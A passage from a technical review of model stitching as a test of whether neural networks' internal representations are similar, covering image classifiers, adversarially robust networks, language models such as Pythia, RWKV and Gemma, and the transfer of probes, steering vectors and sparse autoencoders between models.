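Stitching can still detect missing information when no other cue can replace it. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits*, tested this in particle physics. Their networks pick out jets (sprays of particles from a collision) that were produced by top quarks. One network, ParT, receives every particle in the jet. The other has the same design but receives only a summary of the splittings along the jet's main branch. An average background jet has 43.3 particles, and its summary contains 12.6 splittings.

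At the setting that keeps half of the top-quark jets, ParT had a background rejection of 291, meaning that one background jet in 291 got through. The summary network had a rejection of 136, either because its representation lacked information or because its later layers made poor use of the information it had.

With the summary network as the sender and ParT as the receiver, hybrids joined at five depths scored between 128 and 136. ParT's stronger later layers barely improved on the summary network's own score, so the summary probably lacked the information. When Rai and Ganguly rebuilt the summary from all the branches, the network's score rose to 248.

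Comparing the hybrids with ParT's own rejection of 291 exaggerates the evidence from early joins, because the stitching method itself lowers rejection by squeezing the whole jet into a single list of 128 numbers. ParT stitched to itself at the first join kept only 29% of its rejection, or about 84, which is less than the hybrid with the summary network kept. At the fifth join, ParT stitched to itself scored about 269 and the hybrid 136, so the effect of the sender's missing information is clear there.

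The choice of score also affected the result. The same hybrids kept 99% of ParT's performance when judged by AUC, a common measure of how well a classifier ranks signal above background, so the two representations would have looked interchangeable by that score.

A high penalty can therefore show that information is missing, if the self-stitch control does well and the score is sensitive enough. Networks that use different cues can still have a low penalty when stitched together, as long as each cue predicts the label on the test data.

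### Testing what both networks ignore

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg propose a stricter test in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (ICML 2026). Ordinary stitching checks what they call forward compatibility, which means that the receiver can use the sender's representation. Their test also checks backward compatibility, which means that if the sender represents two inputs the same way, the receiver does too.

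For each training picture $x$, Athanasiadis and colleagues search for another input $x'$ that gives almost the same activations in the sender at the join:

$$\frac{\|S_{\le \ell}(x') - S_{\le \ell}(x)\|}{\|S_{\le \ell}(x)\|} \le \rho$$

where $\rho$ is a small tolerance. They start from random pixels and adjust them over 200 steps. The result can differ from the original picture in any way that the sender ignores.

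They then train the stitching layer on these new inputs, using the receiver's response to $x'$ as the target. If both networks ignore the same information, the receiver responds to $x'$ as it would to $x$, and the layer learns a useful map. Otherwise, the targets are misleading and the hybrid does badly on ordinary test images.

In the coloured-digit case, for example, the colour network might represent a plain red patch the same way as a 0 on a red background, while the digit network would represent the two very differently. The training would then link the colour network's representation of red to the digit network's representation of a blank patch, and the hybrid could not reliably recognise a 0.

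Instead of accuracy, the researchers measure how far the hybrid's probabilities $h(x)$ agree with those of the intact receiver, $R(x)$:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{R(x)^{\top} h(x)}{\max\left(R(x)^{\top}R(x),\; h(x)^{\top}h(x)\right)}$$

If the receiver assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two classes and the hybrid assigns 0.8 and 0.2, the agreement is 0.74/0.82, or about 0.90. If the receiver assigns a probability of 1 to one class and the hybrid assigns 0.1 to each of ten classes, the agreement is 0.1.

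Athanasiadis and colleagues applied both versions of stitching to networks that relied on different information, using CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Ordinary stitching mostly gave high agreement even when the networks used different information. Direct matching was a partial exception, but its agreement also recovered at deeper joins. With invariance-aware stitching, agreement dropped more sharply for the pairs expected to differ. They found the same trend in two convolutional designs and two vision transformers, and reported the results mainly as curves over depth.

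They also tested whether the stitching layer would use a cue that neither network had been trained on. They added a small pixel pattern to each picture, with a different one for each class. In ordinary stitching, the layer used the patterns with every training target. The invariance-aware version largely prevented this with direct matching and with functional latent alignment, which also matches the receiver's later activations. With soft-label matching, the layer still used the patterns, but much less than in ordinary stitching.

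The stricter method doesn't help when training uses the correct labels. The label for $x'$ is the same as for $x$ no matter how the receiver responds to $x'$, so the labels provide no information about what the receiver ignores. Bansal and colleagues used the correct labels as their training target in 2021.

Athanasiadis and colleagues (2025) also compared standard ResNet-18s with robust ones, which are trained to resist adversarial examples. An adversarial example is a picture with tiny changes chosen to make a network answer wrongly. The standard networks classified about 94% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but none under attack, while the robust ones classified about 85% of ordinary pictures and 41% of attacked ones correctly. Ordinary stitching suggests that the two kinds of network are quite similar. Invariance-aware stitching showed much less agreement between them, and the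 most agreement between pairs of robust networks.

The new method's synthetic inputs start from noise, so two networks might respond differently to them but identically to all real photographs. Soft-label matching also failed a basic check on the larger transformer. When the sender and receiver were the same network, the stitching layer only had to copy its input, but it did not learn to do so. The best training target differed between designs, and there is no independent measure of similarity to show which result is right.

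### What remains of the Anna Karenina claim

A low penalty at a late join shows little more than that the sender separates the classes. It is stronger evidence of similarity at the middle joins, where an accurate sender has not yet formed tight class clusters. When Smith and colleagues joined networks from unrelated tasks on real photographs, the hybrids did badly at these joins. The ImageNet and birdsong hybrid scored 25.0% at the third join and 46.2% at the fourth. In the 2021 experiments, separately trained CIFAR-10 networks lost at most about 3 points at any join, so their middle-layer representations must have been in a form that the other network's later layers could continue to process.

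This supports the claim that good networks trained on similar pictures compute intermediate features that each other's later layers can use. It doesn't follow that the networks base their decisions on the same cues. Joining the texture-preferring ImageNet network to the Stylized network lowered the Stylized network's accuracy by less than 2 points at the first two joins. Both kinds of network need edges and simple patterns early on, even if they use them differently later.

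Two networks trained the same way on the same images may well learn the same cues, since training tends to favour the simplest patterns that predict the label. But the low stitching penalty isn't evidence for this, because it would be just as low if the networks had learned different cues.

The stricter test also raises doubt about which networks count as "happy families". The pairs that agreed most were the robust networks, which were about 9 points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the others. Among these networks, the similarity that stitching had missed was associated with resistance to small changes in the input, not with higher accuracy.

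## Joining layers at different depths

Nearly every hybrid so far joined two networks at about the same depth. A stitching layer can also connect a late layer of the sender to an early layer of the receiver, or the reverse, as long as it resizes the activations to fit. If almost any two layers can be stitched together, a low penalty between two layers at the same depth is weak evidence that they are similar.

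Kornblith and colleagues used a check of this kind when they introduced CKA. They tested whether a similarity measure would match each layer in one network to the layer at the same depth in another network with the same design but different random starting weights. This check assumes that layers at the same depth do the same part of the computation in both networks, which is a mild form of the Anna Karenina claim. A simpler check that avoids this assumption is whether the measure finds each layer in a single network most similar to itself.

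### Late layers into early ones

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained ResNets of 16 designs, each with 10 to 18 layers, to above 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs, connecting every block of the sender to every block of the receiver, and trained each stitching layer on the labels for four epochs.

They expected each sender layer to fit one or two receiver layers at a similar depth. Instead, it fitted almost all the receiver layers up to its own relative depth. If the join comes after layer $i$ of a sender with $I$ layers, and the receiver takes over after layer $j$ of its $J$ layers, accuracy was high whenever

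$$\frac{j}{J} \le \frac{i}{I}.$$

The successful joins filled a triangle on a grid of sender layers against receiver layers. Stitching a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34 together produced the same triangle whichever network was the sender. Hybrids that included an untrained network mostly failed, so the stitching layer was not solving the task alone.

The inequality can be rewritten as $i/I + (1 - j/J) \ge 1$, which means that the hybrid contains at least one full network's worth of layers. Outside the triangle, the hybrid skips some processing that a linear map can't replace. The edge of the triangle is therefore some evidence that these networks progress through the task at a similar rate. Inside the triangle, high accuracy doesn't show which layers correspond.

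Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. One is that the late layers still contain the information the early layers need, either because the network keeps most of the image's detail or because information about the class is enough. The other, which they called the "hacking" hypothesis, is that the stitching layer produces activations unlike those the receiver normally gets but that still lead to the right answer.

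The resizing method makes the second explanation plausible for the most distant joins. A ResNet's grids shrink with depth, so to feed a late layer's output into an early layer, the stitching layer had to enlarge the grid by copying each value into a square of positions. When the last stage feeds the first, each square is 8×8. The receiver's early layers normally process edges and textures, but the activations within each square are identical.

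To test whether the label-trained stitching layers were hacking the receiver, Hernandez and colleagues trained other stitching layers to copy the receiver's own activations. If the hypothesis was right, the label-trained layers' output should have been many orders of magnitude further from those activations than the copying layers' output. It was usually further away, but by less than they had predicted and not in every case, so they could not confirm the hypothesis. The copying layers did not reach high accuracy on the task, even after 30 epochs.

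### Early layers into late ones

In *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, Traft (2026) worked on the opposite kind of join, from very early sender layers to very late receiver layers. This required interpolating the sender's activations to the right grid size, using more complex, non-linear stitching layers, and adding a bottleneck to reduce computation. With these changes, a hybrid of the lower layers of a ResNet-50 and the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, came close to the original networks' accuracy on ImageNet.

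This extends stitching to networks with very different designs, but it is weak evidence that their representations are similar, because a non-linear stitching layer can do some of the processing that the hybrid skips.

### Robust and ordinary networks

Networks that resist adversarial examples gave another reason to doubt task-loss fitting. Researchers already had evidence that these robust networks represent pictures differently from ordinary ones. For example, searching for an input that reproduces a robust network's late activations for a picture tends to recover something like that picture, while the same search on an ordinary network does not.

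Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, tested whether stitching would detect the difference. They used two published robust ResNet-18s and their own ordinary ones, all trained on CIFAR-10, and joined them after each of the eight blocks. When they trained the stitching layer on ordinary pictures and labels, every combination worked, with accuracy between that of the two original networks or, when both were robust, sometimes higher.

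Accuracy under attack followed a different pattern. With an ordinary sender, the hybrid lost all its robustness if the join came after the first few blocks. With a robust sender and an ordinary receiver, it stayed robust only at the last joins. Even hybrids of two robust networks lost robustness when joined in the first half.

Stitching a robust network to itself had much the same effect, so a mismatch between the networks does not explain that last result. At almost every join, adding a single linear layer trained on labels raised accuracy on ordinary pictures and lowered robustness.

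Balogh and Jelasity then trained the stitching layers on attacked pictures. Two robust networks could now be stitched together without losing accuracy on either ordinary or attacked pictures. Two ordinary networks could not, and many of their hybrids gave nearly every picture the same answer. A hybrid that always gives the same answer has 10% accuracy under attack when there are ten equally common classes, because an attacker can't change its answer. When the stitching layers were trained on a mixture of ordinary and attacked pictures, hybrids joined at later layers recovered their ordinary accuracy but had almost no robustness.

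The exception was a robust sender joined to an ordinary receiver near the end of the network. This hybrid kept the sender's robustness. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that late layers are easy to exchange because they have already grouped the pictures by class. They supported this by stitching CIFAR-10 networks to a network trained on SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits. When they trained the stitching layer on the sender's task, the last few layers were interchangeable even between these two tasks. Smith and colleagues later gave the same explanation for their colour and digit hybrids.

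### Activations outside the normal range

The same two researchers tested task-loss fitting directly in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights within each group. They compared each block (eight per ResNet, twelve per transformer) with every other block in its own network and every block in the other networks of the same design.

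The table gives the percentage of layers that each measure matched to the right partner. The right partner is the layer itself within one network, and the layer at the same depth between two networks.

| Measure | Within a ResNet | Within a transformer | Between ResNets | Between transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss fitting | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
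| Direct matching, scored by fitting error | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| Canonical correlation | 100 | 100 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Best rotation | 100 | 100 | 19.2 | 18.3 |
| Random choice | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

Task-loss fitting's most serious failure is on the within-network test. In the transformers, it gave the wrong layer as the best match about three quarters of the time. Every stitching layer started from the direct-matching solution, which passes this test perfectly, so training on the labels must have caused the errors.

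Direct matching fully passes only the within-network test. Between ResNets, it identified the right layer about two thirds of the time when scored by the hybrid's accuracy, and between transformers it did little better than chance. Its fitting error identified the right layer more reliably, but that is a structural measure, like CKA. The accuracy scores may understate direct matching's ability because the researchers fitted each map on only 100 pictures, which Athanasiadis and colleagues later found puts this method at a disadvantage.

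The test also penalizes any measure that gives many near-perfect scores. If a receiver works almost equally well with six different sender layers, tiny differences in accuracy decide which one counts as the most similar. Task-loss fitting may therefore score the wrong layers only slightly higher than the right ones. But a measure that can't distinguish a layer from layers far from it is a poor measure of similarity.

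The researchers suspected the cause that Hernandez and colleagues had proposed, and tested it with a better tool. For each receiver layer, they trained a separate network, a detector, to recognise that layer's normal activations. The detector first learned to classify pictures from those activations. The researchers then trained it to give a low "energy" to activations from CIFAR-like pictures and a high energy to activations from a collection of unrelated images. If $z_k$ is the detector's output for class $k$, the energy is

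$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k},$$

which is low when at least one class gets a large output. They then measured how well the energy separated the stitching layer's output from the receiver's own activations. A score of 0.5 means that the detector can't tell them apart, and 1 means that it separates them completely.

With task-loss fitting, the separation was complete for most pairs of layers, even though the hybrids were mostly very accurate. The receiver gave correct answers to activations that its own early layers would not produce. The main exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to the layer at the same depth in another network. In the transformers, and towards the end of the ResNets, even layers joined at the same depth often received abnormal activations. With direct matching, the hybrids were accurate only when the activations were in the normal range.

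Resizing did not explain the problem. In a ResNet that the researchers built with grids of the same size throughout, task-loss fitting still joined distant layers successfully by producing abnormal activations. Distant layers in transformers trained on ImageNet also scored highly with this method, after only five epochs of training the stitching layers.

The detector can distinguish the stitched activations from normal ones, but they could still be meaningful, since a stitching layer could make them abnormal by exaggerating features the receiver does use. The two tests together are evidence that something is wrong, because training on labels both makes the activations abnormal and makes the method worse at recognising a layer as itself.

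*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* also applied two tests devised by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet. The first removes progressively more directions from a layer's activations and checks whether the similarity score falls along with the accuracy of a linear probe. The second compares layers from different depths and training runs, and checks whether the score tracks differences in probe accuracy without being affected by the random initialization. Both tests measure agreement by rank correlation, where 1 is perfect. Direct matching, scored by accuracy, had correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 on the first test and 0.89 to 0.98 on the second, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 and 0.86 to 0.99 for CKA. The paper did not report these tests for task-loss fitting, so the results support direct matching as a measure but don't add to the case against task-loss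 fitting.

### Matching every layer after the join

Direct matching does not account for the receiver's later layers, so Athanasiadis and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, the first version of *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. Their method trains the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's activations at the join and at later layers, up to the last one before the classifier. It does not use the labels or the receiver's final answers.

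In the notation used for the other training targets, with $N$ as the last layer before the classifier, the method searches for

$$\min_t \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{m=\ell}^{N} c_m \, \frac{\|R_{\ell \to m}(t(S_{\le \ell}(x))) - R_{\le m}(x)\|}{\|R_{\le m}(x)\|}\right].$$

Each term compares the hybrid's activations at layer $m$ with the intact receiver's activations for the same picture. At the join, where $m = \ell$, the hybrid's activations are the stitching layer's output. Dividing by the size of the receiver's activations stops layers with large activations from dominating. The weights $c_m$ add up to 1 and are equal by default. In practice, the researchers included only the layers they also used as joins.

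Putting all the weight on the first term gives a rescaled form of direct matching, and putting it all on the last gives something close to the final-feature matching that Mai and colleagues used. The terms in between penalise errors that start small and grow, which Mai and colleagues later found to be a problem with DINOv2 and SigLIP2.

Athanasiadis and colleagues first tested the method on robust and ordinary versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-18 without its shortcut connections, and ResNet-34, training the stitching layers on adversarial images. With labels or soft labels as the target, a hybrid of two ordinary networks could appear robust, although neither network had any robustness. With direct matching or functional latent alignment, a hybrid had some robustness only if at least one of the original networks was robust. Functional latent alignment gave better hybrids than direct matching in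 almost all cases.

This does not fully agree with Balogh and Jelasity, whose label-trained hybrids of ordinary networks got no useful robustness from the same kind of training. The later version of the paper comes closer to their result, reporting that soft-label matching failed on attacked pictures when the receiver was an ordinary network. In both cases, though, the stitching layer worked toward the training target by means that neither original network used.

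Another experiment trained the stitching layer on pictures from only some of the classes. Functional latent alignment improved the hybrid's performance on all the classes, including those left out, and the benefit was clearest when the two networks had learned different tasks. A stitching layer that also works on classes it wasn't trained on is more likely to reflect a general correspondence between the networks' representations.

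The researchers also joined each of the nine positions in one network to each of the nine in another. They found the same one-way pattern as Hernandez and colleagues, in which a join between distant layers worked better in one direction than in the other. Functional latent alignment doesn't use the labels, so the pattern can't come only from a stitching layer that exploits them. Some of the similarity between distant layers therefore seems to be real, in the limited sense that one layer contains much of what the other supplies.

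Layers at the same depth should fit in both directions, while distant layers fit well in only one, which suggests averaging the scores for the two directions. When Athanasiadis and colleagues did this, the scores identified layers at the same depth better for every training target. Part of the failure on the original check therefore came from treating a one-way measure as symmetric.

In the first version, functional latent alignment seemed to resist shortcuts that the researchers had added to the pictures, but in later experiments it used them too. Like direct matching, it also failed to detect the difference between robust and ordinary networks that invariance-aware stitching later revealed.

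### Which of the 2021 results depend on the labels

Bansal and colleagues trained all their stitching layers on labels but joined only layers at corresponding depths. Hernandez and colleagues point out that their own triangle does not contradict those results, because the same-depth joins lie along its edge.

Results with other training targets also support the claim that networks with different random starts fit together. Csiszárik and colleagues' direct matching preserved much of the accuracy at many joins, though not all. In the ResNets, early layers joined at the same depth also received normal activations, even when the stitch was trained on the task loss. The evidence is weaker for late layers and for transformers, where the activations were often abnormal.

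*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* closely repeated one of the self-supervised comparisons, joining a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR to one trained on labels. Direct matching, soft-label matching and functional latent alignment all gave high agreement in the deep layers. With the invariance-aware versions, agreement fell more sharply for this pair than for two label-trained networks, so SimCLR and label training had produced a difference that ordinary stitching did not detect.

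The more-is-better claim has no comparable support. No published study appears to have repeated the data, width or training-time experiments with direct matching or functional latent alignment. Mai and colleagues came closest with their work on CLIP, where a strong sender improved a weak receiver, but they finished training those stitching layers on labels.

This criticism applies less to the failures in the 2021 experiments than to the successes. Task-loss fitting can find unusual ways to get the right answer, so when it fails, the sender probably lacks something the receiver needs, provided the training itself worked. The sharp drop in accuracy for middle layers trained on few pictures is therefore better evidence than the gain from layers trained on many.

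A stricter repeat that found zero penalty would not refute the more-is-better claim. A stitching layer that reproduced the receiver's activations perfectly would also reproduce its mistakes, so the penalty would be zero. A gain can appear only if the match is imperfect in a helpful way. Mai and colleagues similarly suggest that some mismatch may help a hybrid combine two networks' strengths. Such gains are possible, since their label-free hybrid of SigLIP2 and DINOv2 did better than DINOv2.

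The triangle also suggests another explanation for the 2021 gains. A network trained on more pictures, or for longer, might separate the classes earlier, so that its fifth layer separates them as well as a weaker network's sixth or seventh. Joining the two networks at the fifth layer would then resemble joining a late layer to an early one, which is easy when the join is fitted to the task loss. Directly matching layers across all depths could test this. If the better network only separates the classes earlier, the weaker network's fifth layer should best match an earlier layer of the better network. If the better network has improved versions of the same features, the best match should still be at the fifth layer.

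## Stitching experiments on language models

All the 2021 results came from image networks. Bansal and colleagues suggested trying language next, because language tasks vary more than vision tasks. Other researchers have since stitched language models in several ways, though few of their experiments closely repeat the original ones.

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the loss rises by 0.1, that probability is typically about 10% lower. Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token and add to it at every layer. Researchers place the join in this running total, called the residual stream. The stitching layer usually transforms each token's list separately,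 as with vision transformers.

### Models that score alike but work differently

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) stitched very small transformers with three or four layers. The models differed in the non-linear function inside each layer. Some used GeLU, a common choice, and others used SoLU, which amplifies large neuron outputs and shrinks small ones to make neurons easier to interpret. In earlier tests, the two kinds had performed about equally well.

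With a linear stitching layer, a GeLU sender and a SoLU receiver gave a lower loss than the reverse at every join. Brown and colleagues suggest that GeLU representations contain useful information that SoLU ones lack, much as a wide image network's representations do compared with a narrow one's. But the lower loss may also be because SoLU models are easier to stitch into, since they did better than GeLU models when each was stitched to itself.

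Their other experiment used BERT, an older language model. Other researchers had fine-tuned 100 copies of it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test sentences. Some also did fairly well on a harder test, where the two sentences share words but the second doesn't follow from the first. Others failed it almost completely because they relied on shared words and ignored grammar.

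Brown and colleagues took the ten best and ten worst copies on the harder test and joined them in pairs without a stitching layer, which was possible because every copy started from the same pretrained weights. They scored the hybrids on the ordinary sentences. Joins in the early layers barely lowered accuracy. When more than three quarters of the layers came from the sender, joining a good copy to a bad one lowered accuracy significantly, while joining two good copies or two bad ones still barely lowered it.

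So stitching can detect a difference in strategy that ordinary accuracy doesn't show, although it didn't for the colour and digit networks. It may have worked here because these hybrids had no stitching layer to adapt one strategy's output to the other. The result is also evidence against the second half of Tolstoy's sentence, because the bad copies were interchangeable and so had apparently all failed in the same way.

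### Small and large models from one family

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined a smaller and a larger model from each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. Their stitching layers were affine maps (a matrix plus a constant) fitted by direct matching. They trained the small-to-large and large-to-small maps together, with an extra loss term that pushed each to undo the other.

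The table gives the losses on web text. The arrows run from sender to receiver.

| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small → large | Large → small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

None of the three families showed the negative penalty that the more-is-better claim predicts for a large sender and a small receiver. With the large model as sender, the penalties were 0.61, 0.28 and 0.21, which were smaller than those in the other order (0.85, 0.31 and 0.92).

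This is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems, because direct matching is meant to bring the penalty to zero, not below it. The depth of the joins also matters. Chen and colleagues joined the models at the layers whose activations were most correlated, which for Pythia were layer 3 of 6 in the small model and layer 4 of 12 in the large one. The large-to-small hybrid therefore had a third of the large network and half of the small one. Hernandez and colleagues had found that image hybrids with less than one full network's worth of layers do badly. The GPT-2 hybrid fell short of a full network by less. The Gemma models, joined at almost the same relative depth, had the lowest penalty.

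Chen and colleagues also mapped activations to the other model's space and back before continuing in the original model. This round trip raised the loss by less than 1% for the small models. For the large models, the increase was between 1.4% and 13%, as expected when a longer list of numbers has to pass through a shorter one.

Sanyal and colleagues joined the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B to the later layers of the 3B version to find the best joins for building medium-sized models. They compared their hybrids with those from another selection method, and this comparison tests neither of the 2021 claims.

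### Two families with a self-stitch control

*NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest language test of the more-is-better claim. It joined a Pythia model to RWKV, which carries a fixed-size summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token. To make stitching easier, Kotama and colleagues chose two models with about 7 billion weights each and the same number of layers, width and way of dividing text into tokens.

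The stitching layer translates each model's activations into a shared space and back. It was trained to restore each model's own activations and to give the same token similar coordinates in the shared space across models. The training used no answers to the test questions. The self-stitch control passes a model's activations through the shared space and back into the same model.

Pythia scored higher than RWKV on both sets of science questions, with 65.3% against 61.8% on ARC-Easy and 81.0% against 67.0% on SciQ. The table shows accuracy in per cent with Pythia as the sender and RWKV as the receiver, beside RWKV's self-stitch control.

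| Layers from sender (of 32) | ARC-Easy, hybrid | ARC-Easy, control | SciQ, hybrid | SciQ, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.2 | 62.8 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| 9 | 57.3 | 59.8 | 64.6 | 66.7 |
| 17 | 57.5 | 54.8 | 68.0 | 59.8 |
| 25 | 59.6 | 52.2 | 69.9 | 57.9 |

No hybrid in this order was significantly better than intact RWKV. Compared with the control, though, early layers from Pythia, the better model, raised accuracy by 3 to 12 points at the two later joins. In the reverse order, RWKV's early layers lowered accuracy by 3 to 19 points compared with Pythia's own control. The more-is-better claim predicts this pattern.

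At every layer, the stitching layer reconstructed RWKV's activations less accurately from Pythia's activations than from RWKV's own. The hybrid still answered more questions correctly at the later joins, so the gain must have come from something useful in the mismatch.

Only one hybrid significantly outperformed intact RWKV, by 3.9 points on SciQ. RWKV supplied its first five layers and Pythia the rest. The weaker model was therefore the sender, so this is not a more-is-better result. The advantage also disappeared when Kotama and colleagues stopped adjusting the scores for answer length.

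Which model is "better" also depends on the test. RWKV was better at predicting the next token, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 3.42 on instruction data, against 5.19 for Pythia. Yet putting five layers of RWKV, the stronger sender by this measure, in front of Pythia raised Pythia's perplexity to 6.40. In the other order, RWKV's perplexity rose only to 3.85. The results on the question sets therefore support the more-is-better claim, but those on next-token prediction do not.

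The match between the two models was also fairly specific to the instruction data on which Kotama and colleagues had trained the stitching layer. On Wikipedia articles, the hybrid with five Pythia layers had a perplexity of 45.0, compared with 11.3 for RWKV alone. Fitting an affine map to the articles lowered the hybrid's perplexity to 21.7, so part of the increase came from the stitching layer rather than the models.

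### When close matches fail

A stitching layer can reproduce the receiver's activations closely and still give a useless hybrid. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) fitted a linear map from the activations of Pythia 160M to those of the receiver, Pythia 410M. The mapped activations pointed in almost the same direction as the receiver's own, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). Zhang and Xin then replaced the receiver's activations with the mapped ones while it answered 396 questions that required combining several facts.

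The intact receiver got about 35 questions right. With the replaced activations, it got about one right, and about three after the researchers corrected the activations' length, which had been far too small. Putting the receiver's own activations back by the same procedure changed nothing, so the procedure did not cause the drop.

Other papers cite this result as evidence that matching representations does not guarantee exchangeable parts, and it does show that a high cosine similarity is not enough. It is weaker evidence on whether a better sender can help, because the sender was the smaller model and the receiver could answer only 9% of the questions to begin with. Even Chen and colleagues' working Pythia hybrid with a small sender had a penalty of 0.85, which cuts the typical probability of the right token by more than half. A penalty that large could easily ruin answers that depend on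 several facts.

In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found a similar gap between model families. Non-linear maps between Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral identified the right activation from 20 candidates 45–50% of the time, against 5% by chance. When he inserted the mapped activations while the receiving model was generating text, they moved its output towards the original question in only one of three pairs, from Qwen2 to Phi-3. The effect appeared in 7 of 30 trials and in none of the controls. The two pairs with Mistral as the receiver showed no effect, although their activations had matched just as well.

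Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, had more success, but only after excluding many models. They first tested whether a linear map could match nine models' middle-layer activations to those of Llama 3.2 3B. For each text, the map had to identify the right activation among 4,096. It did so at least 98% of the time for four models, but less than 5% of the time for the other five, which included Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

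This is a problem for the Anna Karenina claim if "alike" means alike up to a linear map, because the excluded models are also capable. But the failure may be partly due to the method. Cárdenas Piepereit found a match for Mistral with a non-linear map, though on a much easier test. He also found that a few very large activations can distort linear comparisons so badly that untrained models look more alike than trained ones.

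Among the compatible models, Kim and colleagues replaced one model's activation for the last token with another's. The receiver chose the same next token as it would have without the replacement 72–88% of the time, compared with 92–98% when its own activation made the round trip. The loss rose by at most 0.07 for four of the five receivers, and by 0.27 to 0.38 for OLMo 2. This is an easier test than full stitching because the receiver kept its own activations for all the earlier tokens.

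### Exchange without a stitching layer

*Neural Interoperability Protocols* (Bagheri, 2026) tests whether equal skill is enough to make networks' parts interchangeable without a stitching layer. Bagheri trained eight tiny networks, with 2,816 weights each, to look up the value that belongs to a given key. The task resembles one that language models often perform, though these networks are not language models. Each network had to pass its information through a list of four numbers in the middle, and Bagheri moved that list from one network to another.

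Four of the networks trained only on the task, while the other four also had a shared target for what the four numbers should mean. All eight got every answer right on their own. When Bagheri exchanged the lists on new examples, the networks with the shared target still got every answer right, but the task-only networks got 35.65% of them right.

This property is stricter than the one stitching tests. Suppose two networks represent the same four possibilities but assign them to the four positions in different orders. A stitching layer could reorder them, leaving no penalty. Without one, the receiving network would interpret a possibility correctly only where the two orders agree. If each network's order were random, that would happen for one possibility in four on average, giving 25% accuracy. A result of 35.65% is therefore close to what one would expect from networks that contain the same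 information and differ only in arbitrary conventions, so it is not evidence against the Anna Karenina claim.

Another of Bagheri's experiments separates shared information from shared conventions. Each network had to track four facts, but only three had a shared target. Those three transferred with 95% accuracy, and the fourth with 26%, about the level of guessing, although each network could still decode it perfectly from its own activations. The BERT copies didn't need a stitching layer because their common pretrained weights had already set the conventions.

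With conventions fixed, a better sender can also directly improve the receiver's performance. In a separate test on photographs, Bagheri exchanged activations between image networks of two designs, trained towards a shared target. Activations from the stronger design raised the weaker one's score from 0.39 to 0.47, while activations from the weaker design lowered the stronger one's score from 0.48 to 0.36. All 16 pairs in each direction showed the same pattern. He notes that the difference could come from the receivers' sensitivity rather than the senders' quality.

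### Experiments still missing

None of these studies repeats the simplest 2021 experiment with language models, stitching together two that differ only in their random starting weights. Kotama and colleagues come closest to testing the Anna Karenina claim with suitable controls. They trained without answers, stitched each model to itself, and showed that the match disappeared when they paired activations from different tokens. But they tested only one convenient pair of models and used no untrained sender.

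Testing the more-is-better claim requires one receiver and several senders that differ only in training data, training time or width. Chen and colleagues varied model size, but they paired each receiver with only one sender, and the relative depths differed. The Pythia models would suit this test because their developers published snapshots from throughout training.

### Carrying findings from one model to another

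The evidence is better on the more practical question of whether tools built for one model's activations work on another's. Chen and colleagues transferred linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders between models. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change a model's behaviour. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

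The transfer needs no new training. Suppose an autoencoder for the small model reads features with a matrix $W_e$ and writes them back with $W_d$. If $P_\downarrow$ and $P_\uparrow$ are the matrices that map activations from large to small and from small to large, the large model's version uses

$$W_e' = P_\downarrow W_e, \qquad W_d' = W_d P_\uparrow.$$

Probes transferred well. On eight yes-or-no classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia 70M was about as accurate on Pythia 160M's mapped activations as a probe trained directly on Pythia 160M. Steering vectors transferred less reliably. Vectors that made one Gemma model reply in a different language worked in the other Gemma model for some languages but hardly at all for others, and tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than the language vectors.

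The autoencoders lost the most when transferred. In Gemma, the transferred version left up to 42% of the variation in the larger model's activations unexplained. It can only use as many independent directions as the small model has, so it misses anything the large model stores in other directions. In Pythia, starting from the transferred version still reduced the computation needed to train a good autoencoder for the larger model by 30–50%.

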